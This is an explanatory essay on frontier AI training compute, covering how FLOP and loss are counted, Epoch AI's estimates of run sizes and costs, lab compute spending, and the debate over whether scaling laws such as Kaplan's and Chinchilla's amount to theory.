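# Computing scale and theoretical understanding in frontier AI training

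## Training compute, loss and what counts as theory

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Programmers write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the program to improve its predictions. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have improved their models partly by using far more computation in training. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

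Theory has not kept pace with computing scale. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about such a theory, but they concede that practitioners still find their training methods largely by trial and error. The labs do have scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs that relate a model's size, data and computing to how well it predicts text. Researchers disagree about whether these formulas are enough to count as theory. To follow the disagreement, a reader needs to know what goes into a training run and what the labs measure when it ends.

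### How a lab makes a model

Engineers first choose an architecture, today usually a version of the Transformer, a neural network design from 2017. The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights. The weights start out random, so the network's output is noise at first.

A program called a tokenizer cuts the training text into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary, most of them words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its dataset of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word.

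Pretraining repeats one short cycle an enormous number of times. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the cycle step by step. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and computes a penalty called the loss. Backpropagation calculates how each parameter contributed to the loss, and the program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the actual token more likely. Nobody writes grammar or chemistry into the model. Developers hope that the regularities that help it predict one passage will also help with the next.

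The resulting base model continues text well but has not been trained to carry out tasks. Labs usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, and a checking program or another model scores the attempt. The model is then updated to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining gives the model knowledge, the later stages let it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software that supplies tools lets it put the knowledge to use. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and the stages are surely less distinct than it suggests, but it explains why labs do both pretraining and later training.

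### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP per second, which appears on chip specifications, is a speed. FLOP alone is a total.) For pretraining a Transformer, a simple rule gives a good approximation:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used the rule in their 2020 paper, and it has been the standard estimate since.

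The 6 is the number of operations that training performs for each parameter per token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the network multiplies a parameter w by an incoming value x and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, an error signal travels back through the network from the prediction. Multiplying this signal by x gives how the loss would change if w changed, and the program uses this result to adjust w. Multiplying the signal by w gives how much of the error to send to the previous layer. Each product is again added to a running total, so the backward pass takes four operations, which makes six in all. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the same figure for whole matrices.

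Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about a quarter of 10^26 FLOP, a threshold in several AI rules. Many current models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer holds many alternative blocks and routes each token through only a few of them. Such a model might store more than a trillion parameters but use 200 billion on any one token. N counts only these active parameters because the rest require no computation for that token.

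PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This matches the rule, since six times the parameters times the tokens is 7.52 × 10^22.

The rule leaves out attention, the part of a Transformer that compares each token with the others in the passage. Attention compute grows with the square of the passage's length. By the textbook's count, in a network about 8,000 values wide, attention takes as much compute as everything else only when passages reach about 64,000 tokens. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, counts only the half of the comparisons that a left-to-right model has to make, which roughly doubles that length. Leaving out attention makes little difference for ordinary pretraining. RL compute has to be counted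 separately because the model must write its attempts before it can learn from them, and writing takes about two operations per active parameter for every token.

Outsiders often know neither N nor D, but they can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the run achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, puts that share at around 30 to 50% for large runs and uses ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, as an example. Its training took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on chips with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 30% utilisation the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Estimates are much less certain when even the hardware details are secondhand. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 relies on such reports, and the group gives estimates of that grade a 90% interval that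 extends by a factor of about 31 in each direction.

### Loss, perplexity and compression

Compute measures the resources a lab puts into training, and loss is the usual measure of the result of pretraining. Loss is the model's average surprise per token of a text. The surprise at a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Base-2 logarithms give surprise in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, so one bit is about 0.69 nats. Raschka explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model, reading from left to right, gave the four words the probabilities below.

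| Token | Probability | Surprise in bits | Surprise in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/16 | 4 | 2.77 |
| really | 1/32 | 5 | 3.47 |
| like | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 1/64 | 6 | 4.16 |
| Average | | 4 | 2.77 |

The loss on this sentence is 2.77 nats per token. Researchers also call loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 16, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

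The same probabilities determine how far the sentence can be compressed. The product of the four probabilities is 1/65,536, or 1/2^16. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece that belongs to "I", divides that piece among all possible second tokens, and so on. After four tokens the remaining interval is 1/65,536 wide, and naming a point inside it takes 16 bits, give or take one or two. Anyone with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the sentence exactly. Ordinary storage, at 8 bits for each of the 23 characters, would take 184 bits.

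Now suppose a better model gives "chocolate" a probability of 1/16. The file shrinks to about 14 bits, the loss falls to 2.43 nats and the perplexity falls to about 11.3. All three change together because they are the same quantity in different units. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) state formally in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that training a model to minimise its loss is training it to compress as tightly as possible.

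In tests, Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained mostly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, against 58.5% for the image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. By learning to predict text, the model had evidently learned something more general than text. The method is impractical for storing files because the recipient also needs the model. Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but adding the model's parameters brought the total to 14 times the original.

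Some researchers treat loss as more than a technical readout, partly because of its link with compression. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most modern methods use an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) therefore proposes loss as a common measure for comparing developers.

Loss is a useful measure only on text that the model has not trained on, because a model can reach a very low loss on its training text by memorising it. Researchers therefore set some text aside as held-out data and measure the loss there. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens. OpenAI took its held-out set from its own codebase and measured the loss of 13 of its models on it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written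 for the evaluation group METR, analyses those results.

Loss is harder to compare between labs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that different tokenizers and datasets produce different scores. If another tokenizer split "chocolate" into two tokens and the chocolate sentence still took 16 bits in total, the average would be over five tokens instead of four, and the loss would drop from 4 bits per token to 3.2 with no improvement in the model. Dividing the total by the number of characters, as compression researchers in effect do, removes the distortion from tokenizers. It doesn't address Mowshowitz's other objection, that a base model's loss covers only pretraining and misses everything that RL adds.

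### Three meanings of "understanding"

People who argue over whether anyone understands these systems use the one word for three different achievements.

One is a fitted regularity that extrapolates. Johannes Kepler fitted curves to observations and found that the planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers forecast where Mars would be without knowing why. Simon and colleagues place scaling laws in the same class as the laws of Kepler and Boyle. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute over eight orders of magnitude. They added that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero. The fit does not show where it will flatten, which is a characteristic weakness of regularities without a derivation.

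A theory would derive the scaling law from something more basic, as Isaac Newton derived Kepler's ellipses from a law of gravity. Newton's law also shows when orbits depart from those ellipses, which happens when other planets pull hard enough to matter. For neural networks, the derivation would start from the architecture, the data and the update rule, and would give the law's exponents and the conditions under which it breaks down. Simon and colleagues call for such a theory and name the project learning mechanics. They point out that nothing about training is hidden, since an experimenter can record every parameter and every update. They see complexity as the obstacle, because a vast number of parts interact and the data are hard to describe simply.

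The remaining sense concerns what one particular model computes and why it acts as it does. In the example, the questions would include why the model gave "like" a probability of one half, which of its 200 billion parameters were responsible, and whether they would produce the same behaviour in an untested setting. Interpretability researchers try to answer such questions by studying the model's internal workings. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics.

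Success in one of these does not bring success in the others. A flawless derivation of the scaling law would predict average loss over trillions of tokens, but it might not explain why a model refuses a request or lies. A complete account of how one model works might not help forecast the loss of a model ten times larger. Much of the dispute over scaling depends on which achievement people have in mind, and those who seem to contradict each other are sometimes talking about different ones.

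Three positions recur. The first is that scaling works without theory: developers have built steadily better models using fitted regularities, so they don't need to wait for a derivation. The second is that scaling without understanding is unsafe, because a forecast of loss does not show what a system will be able to do or why it will act as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the labs whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked of OpenAI's loss figures that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. The third is that a theory is within reach, since researchers can inspect the equations of training and partial results already explain some of what networks do.

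## How much compute frontier labs use and what it costs

Frontier labs rarely publish the size of their training runs, so the fivefold yearly growth mentioned above is an outside estimate. It comes from Epoch AI's public database, *Data on AI Models*, which covers more than 3,000 models, though the trend line uses only a small part of it. Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute at release. The yearly growth rate comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date for these models.

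Epoch AI's 90% interval for that rate is 4 to 6 times a year. Compute growing at that rate doubles every 5.2 months, and the largest runs have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. An earlier Epoch AI analysis measured growth in four sets of models: all notable models, frontier models, the top language models, and the top models within leading companies. Growth was 4 to 5 times a year in each set, so the choice of sample has little effect on the rate.

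Epoch AI selects models by the size of their training runs, which affects what the rate means. The most capable model in the world would be left out of the sample if its training run were modest.

Cost has grown more slowly, at 3.5 times a year by Epoch AI's estimate. With compute growing 5 times a year, each dollar bought about 43% more compute than the year before (5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43). Epoch's separate figure for chips is similar, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year since 2023, though unevenly. It barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips.

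### Estimating a run that nobody has described

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, shows how rough these estimates are. Epoch AI estimated that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. It based the chip count partly on satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about 63,000 chips running for 122 days, or 185 million chip-hours, at a cost of roughly $390 million. The cost would be $130 million with every input at its low end and $1.2 billion with every input at its high end.

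For other models, Epoch AI had no information about the training cluster, so it assigned a range of FLOP directly. The range was 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 for GPT-4o and 10^24 to 10^26, a hundredfold spread, for the video generator Sora Turbo. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, which learned by RL to work through problems at length, Epoch AI assumed that the added training took 1% to 30% as much compute as training the base model.

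Errors like these affect the trend less than they affect any single entry. A threefold error for one model barely moves a trend line that spans a 10,000-fold rise. A constant bias across all the estimates would shift the line up or down without changing its slope, so the growth rate is wrong only if the bias grows over time. Suppose outside estimates were accurate in 2020 and drifted to three times too high by 2026. True growth would then have been about 4.2 times a year, which is still inside Epoch AI's interval.

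### More chips, longer runs and better chips

A training run's compute is the product of chip count, running time, chip speed and utilisation, so the logarithms of these factors add up to the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI calculates each factor's share of compute growth by dividing the logarithm of that factor's growth rate by the sum of the logarithms of all four growth rates.

Larger clusters have probably contributed most to the growth in training compute since 2018, according to *Data on AI Models*. Faster chips and longer runs have also contributed. Epoch AI found, from 38 frontier models with known or estimated durations, that training time has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020. It attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs. At the post-2020 rates alone, with compute growing 5 times a year, the share is nearer a fifth (log 1.4 / log 5 = 21%). Utilisation, the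 fourth factor, has contributed little. Epoch AI found that it grew 1.1 times a year, based on only 22 models, and left it out of the breakdown.

Run length is also the factor with the clearest ceiling. A lab that starts a run commits itself to the chips and training methods of that day. A competitor who starts later gets better ones. Epoch AI's estimate takes methods to improve 3 times a year and chips 1.35 times a year per dollar, or about 4.05 times together. Now suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts L years before it. The useful work it gets done is proportional to

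L × 4.05^(−L)

The first factor increases with the length of the run, and the second decreases the earlier the run starts. Their product is largest when L = 1/ln(4.05), which is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The comparison below sets a 12-month run at 1.

| Length of run | Useful work by the same finishing date |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.71 |
| 6 months | 1.01 |
| 8.6 months | 1.07 |
| 12 months | 1.00 |
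| 24 months | 0.49 |

A lab that trains for a full year instead of the optimal 8.6 months loses only about 6% of what it could have had, so there is little reason to expect run lengths to stop growing abruptly at nine months. A two-year run loses more than half. Epoch AI puts the limit between 6.1 and 14.2 months, and on current trends frontier runs will reach it around May 2027, give or take two years.

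Once training runs stop getting longer, compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5, unless labs add chips faster to make up for it. Faster progress in methods would shorten the best run length, to 5.7 months if methods improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range. Engineers can add new chips to a run already under way, which weakens the case against starting early. Some of that case remains, because a lab that has bought chips today cannot spend the same money on better ones next year.

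### Anthropic's disclosure

In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). The statement was an early hint that leading models might need less compute than outsiders supposed.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish, now its chief architect, who wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper together, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases much less. These include models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the compute disclosure in detail. In December 2026, Kaplan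 (2026) also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs grew from there at the trend rate of 5 times a year, they would reach around 5 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2026. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a fiftieth of that.

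The disclosure is consistent with the trend, because the trend describes the largest training runs and these models would not be among them. For years the trend also tracked the compute behind the best models, but for at least one leading lab it no longer does. Kaplan attributes this to better methods, which he says have done more than compute to raise capabilities in recent years.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025. The trend line is therefore fitted mostly to earlier models and is weak evidence of what the labs did in 2026.

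backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to a clarification from McCandlish that the total includes RL. Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator who publishes detailed guesses about the labs' hardware, replied with a revision. Nesov had estimated the initial pretraining of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. The revised guess is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP under the 6ND rule. These two moderate corrections bring the estimate below Anthropic's threshold.

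The earlier figure depended partly on Nesov's assumption that Opus 4 was trained with 8-bit numbers. He now thinks 16-bit more likely. Chips typically compute twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, at lower precision, so an hour of training on the same chip yields about twice as many FLOP. An estimate that doesn't state the precision can therefore be off by a factor of two, apart from any other errors.

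Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, but McCandlish does not say which. Nesov points out that it is consistent with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, the company's biggest models, and probably for Opus 5.5. The statement therefore does not establish that all frontier models are now trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov also expects Anthropic's next large model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The company has postponed that model's pretraining until January 2027.

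Kaplan goes further about the future, however, and suggests that as methods improve, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run passing 10^26 FLOP, even if it placed no limit on the speed of its research. This possibility matters for laws that use training compute as a threshold. It also raises a question about money, because a run of that size is cheap by these companies' standards.

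### The price of one run

An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and a well-run training job achieves about 40% of it, or 4 × 10^14. The price of 10^26 FLOP follows in three steps:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = 69 million chip-hours

69 million × 2 dollars = 139 million dollars

The going rate in 2024 was $2 per chip per hour. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that prices had risen about 30% that year as labs competed for chips. A 30% increase from $2 would raise the cost of the run to about $180 million. The run would take 58 days on 50,000 chips.

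Utilisation affects the cost of training at least as much as the hourly price of a chip does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula for Chinese labs but assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of peak, because those labs train on a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. At 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP then costs 120 to 560 million dollars. RL costs more per operation than pretraining because the chips are less busy while the model is writing attempts. An operation at 10% utilisation costs four times as much as one at 40%.

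This arithmetic helps to judge Epoch AI's 2024 projection that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which the Longterm Wiki still lists among the group's main findings. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about 690 million dollars at 2 dollars an hour. If costs grow 3.5 times a year, they would pass a billion dollars only a few months after that. If Nesov is right about Anthropic's next large model, training it would cost around 2 billion dollars at the same hourly rate, and somewhat less on newer chips.

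The forecast looks about right for the very largest runs, though its date may be a little late. It is now a poor guide to the cost of training a leading model, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models probably cost a few hundred million dollars at most.

### The size of the total bill

Labs spend far more on compute than any single training run costs. From July to September 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). A $180 million run is less than 2% of that amount. In all of 2023, the company spent $433 million.

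OpenAI is larger, though You finds that its spending is growing more slowly, tripling each year while Anthropic's quadruples. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had a million or more by then, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned around 4 to 5 million, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of them.

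A million H100s running at 40% of peak for a year would perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use less than 1% of that. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. It could in principle finish such a run in about 46 hours. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

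Buildings on this scale take roughly two years to construct. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Labs mostly rent, so cloud companies pay the upfront cost. Anthropic, for instance, has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2.

Revenue has risen steeply too. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annual rate at over 40 billion dollars in August 2026, up from 13 billion a year before. Anthropic's rose from 1 billion to 9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. Even so, Anthropic's optimistic projections for 2025, which Epoch AI used in a breakdown of the company's spending, were for a loss of 5.2 billion dollars on revenue of 4.5 billion, which means expenses of about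 9.7 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, a 20% share would grow to 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Continuing to quadruple each year would then require world spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually, from a base that is already close to a trillion dollars. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. No lab can overcome this limit through its own engineering alone, which makes it firmer than the limit on run length.

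### Where the money goes

OpenAI's accounts for 2024 give the clearest view of how a frontier lab divides its compute spending. Documents shown to investors, and later to journalists, listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users), and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, Epoch adds the two to get $5 billion for research and development.

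Epoch AI estimates that only about 500 million dollars of that spending went to the final training runs of models OpenAI released. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that amount. The other 4.5 billion or so went to compute that didn't directly train a released model.

The estimate is partly a projection, because the documents date from September 2024 and the last quarter had not yet happened. The 500 million dollar figure also depends on the cost of GPT-4.5, which is uncertain. Even if that run cost 1.2 billion dollars, final runs would make up only about a quarter of the total.

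Data from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, made it possible to check whether OpenAI was unusual. Both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose their compute spending. They also publish most of their models. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
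|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | 5 billion dollars | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | 141 million dollars | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | 216 million dollars | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the remaining budget still includes the research that went into them.

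All three figures are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail, engineers stop to debug, and machines sit idle between tests. If experiments achieve half the utilisation of the final run, a final run that takes 10% of the spending performs about 18% of the operations, which is still a minority.

Salaries are a small expense compared with compute, despite the publicity they get. *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at roughly 14 million dollars in May 2026. Revenue was then running at between 30 and 45 billion dollars a year, which implies two to three thousand employees. At an average of a million dollars each, a generous guess, they would cost 2 to 3 billion dollars a year, compared with nearly 40 billion for compute at the third-quarter rate.

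Serving users takes a large and variable share of compute spending. OpenAI's 1.8 billion dollars for 2024 presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Anthropic's compute bill reportedly doubled from about 3 billion dollars to 6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, while its revenue also grew fast. It is unclear from the total how much of the increase went to serving customers and how much to research.

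Anthropic has started to publish this division. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, along with measures of how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that one motive is that outsiders can verify compute more easily than most other inputs to research. Without the split, a lab's total spending would not show whether it had sped up its research by moving chips away from customers.

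### What the experiments buy

Before a final training run, a lab trains many smaller models to test which changes to the architecture, data and training settings help, and whether they still help as the models grow. Epoch AI calls the trials that prepare directly for a final run "derisking runs". Labs also generate synthetic data (model-written text for training other models) and train some models they never release. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research for these reasons, even though the compute used in one run no longer indicates how capable the resulting model is.

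Labs spend much of this money because they have no theory that would let them calculate the results of training in advance. An aircraft maker also tests its designs, but it can calculate a wing's lift before building the wing. A lab that wants to know whether a new mixture of training data will help a large model has little choice but to train several small models on it and extrapolate. If OpenAI had been able to derive such answers from the architecture and the data, it could have saved part of the 4.5 billion dollars it spent outside its final training runs in 2024.

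It is hard to determine how much of the spending outside final training runs goes to trial and error. Some of it pays for synthetic data, which goes into the finished product and which a lab would have to pay for even with a perfect theory. Some may also have gone to models that worked as expected but that labs kept internal for commercial reasons. Total spending outside final runs is therefore an upper limit on the cost of trial and error, and the true amount could be well below it.

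Companies behind the frontier offer a way to test the idea. They can learn what works from published papers, rumours, or the outputs of stronger models, so they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research budget on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, fits this prediction, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. Z.ai, also behind the frontier, spends about the same share as OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

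## The case that scaling works without theory

Researchers who think scaling works without theory accept that trial and error costs the labs billions of dollars a year, but consider the money well spent. In their view, AI has advanced mainly because people applied more and more computing to simple methods, which worked long before anyone could explain why. As evidence, they can cite seventy years of AI history and, since 2020, formulas for how performance improves with scale.

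### From chess programs to compressors

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It argues that the most successful methods in AI have been general ones that improve with more computing power. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge of the problem the obvious way to improve a program. But the cost of computing falls exponentially, so in little more time than a typical project takes, a general method running on far more computing power overtakes the hand-built program.

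Chess is the clearest example. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of possible moves. Many computer-chess researchers had instead tried to encode human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls their dismay. He saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, though he has since questioned whether language models fit it.

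The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. People had designed the image-recognition networks of the time to assume that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Transformers, which people designed too. But this kind of assumption is far more general than a chess program's rules about pawns and king safety.

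In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the bolder claim that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will follow because it helps the network predict its data. Gwern based this on GPT-3, which OpenAI had just released. It had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, although nobody had trained it to do so.

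Gwern's reasoning starts from what a model has to learn at each stage of training. An untrained model needs 8 bits to encode each character of text. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces that to about 5 bits, and learning words and grammar reduces it further. The remaining gains are small but require harder skills. To predict the last line of a proof or the next move in a negotiation, a model needs something that works like reasoning. Gwern therefore expected the last fractions of a bit before the human level, around 0.7 bits per character, to matter most.

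Pachocki made the most recent statement of this position in November 2026, when he claimed that most modern methods are "harnessing" the intelligence of a trained compressor. He describes training the compressor as much simpler and less interpretable than the methods that draw on it. He does not claim to know how this training gives rise to intelligence.

Put together, these writers' views make an argument with four premises:

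1. For a given training method, loss falls along a smooth curve, which developers can fit on small runs and extend to large ones.
2. Models with lower loss have better and broader abilities, because predicting text well requires them.
3. Labs can keep obtaining more computing.
4. When a fitted curve is wrong, experiments expose the error and correct it sooner than theorists would.

According to this argument, developers can keep building better models without knowing why the scaling curve has its shape. The argument leaves open whether theory has value and whether the resulting models are safe.

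The link between loss and ability is the least mathematical part of the case. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on OpenAI's model of that name, quotes a team member on the two characteristics that define the GPT approach. The first is that test loss "scales predictably and magically", and the second is that lower test loss means greater intelligence, in ways the speaker calls mysterious.

The preference for experiments has some support in the history of learning theory, because a developer who followed classical statistics would have kept models small. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists by Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), classical statistics gave good reasons to expect large networks to fail. A model with more parameters than training examples was expected to fit the noise in its data and predict badly. In practice, error does rise as a model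 approaches the size at which it can fit its training data perfectly, but then falls again as the model grows further, a pattern known as double descent. Training was also expected to get stuck in poor solutions, but it mostly doesn't.

Theorists have since proved that such overfitting can be harmless in some simple cases, including linear regression under explicit conditions. But Lavie and colleagues find a substantial gap between theory and practice, since networks often perform well when the proofs' conditions do not hold.

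### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues gave the scaling position its first precise evidence from language models. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They plotted the losses on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line, and the points fell on straight lines. For compute, divided as well as possible between model size and data, the line was

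L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, as long as the model had enough data.

The network's shape had almost no effect on its loss, while its size had a large one. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about the same number of parameters. This result illustrates Sutton's argument very well, because designers might have spent a lot of effort choosing the shape.

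"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also advised labs on how to spend a larger compute budget. The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, so a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that big models might matter more than big data.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) noted that its laws could not all hold indefinitely. Its own formula implied that data had to grow as C^0.54, where C is training compute, to keep a growing model from overfitting, but it recommended increasing data only as C^0.27. If a lab followed that advice far enough, the compute law would predict a lower loss than was possible with so little data. The paper put this point very roughly at 10^24 FLOP and said that the laws had to fail there or earlier. Later experiments put the exponent for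 data at about 0.5, so the conflict was an early sign that the recommended exponent was too low.

### The Chinchilla correction

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) revisited the question of how best to split compute between model size and training data. It used three methods and more than 400 training runs, with models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, most of them larger than Kaplan's.

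In one method, the researchers fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving each model as many tokens as the budget allowed, so smaller models trained on more text. Plotting final loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget, with the best size at the bottom. Across the nine budgets, the best size grew as C^0.49, where C is compute. Another method, which compared loss throughout each run, gave an exponent of 0.50. As compute increases, model size and training data should therefore grow at about the same rate.

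For their remaining method they fitted a single formula to all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are fitted constants.

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. For example, no predictor can be sure which of several suitable names a novelist will give a character. E is also the limit on how far the text can be compressed.

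A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size. Even with unlimited training, a small network cannot represent everything that would help it predict.

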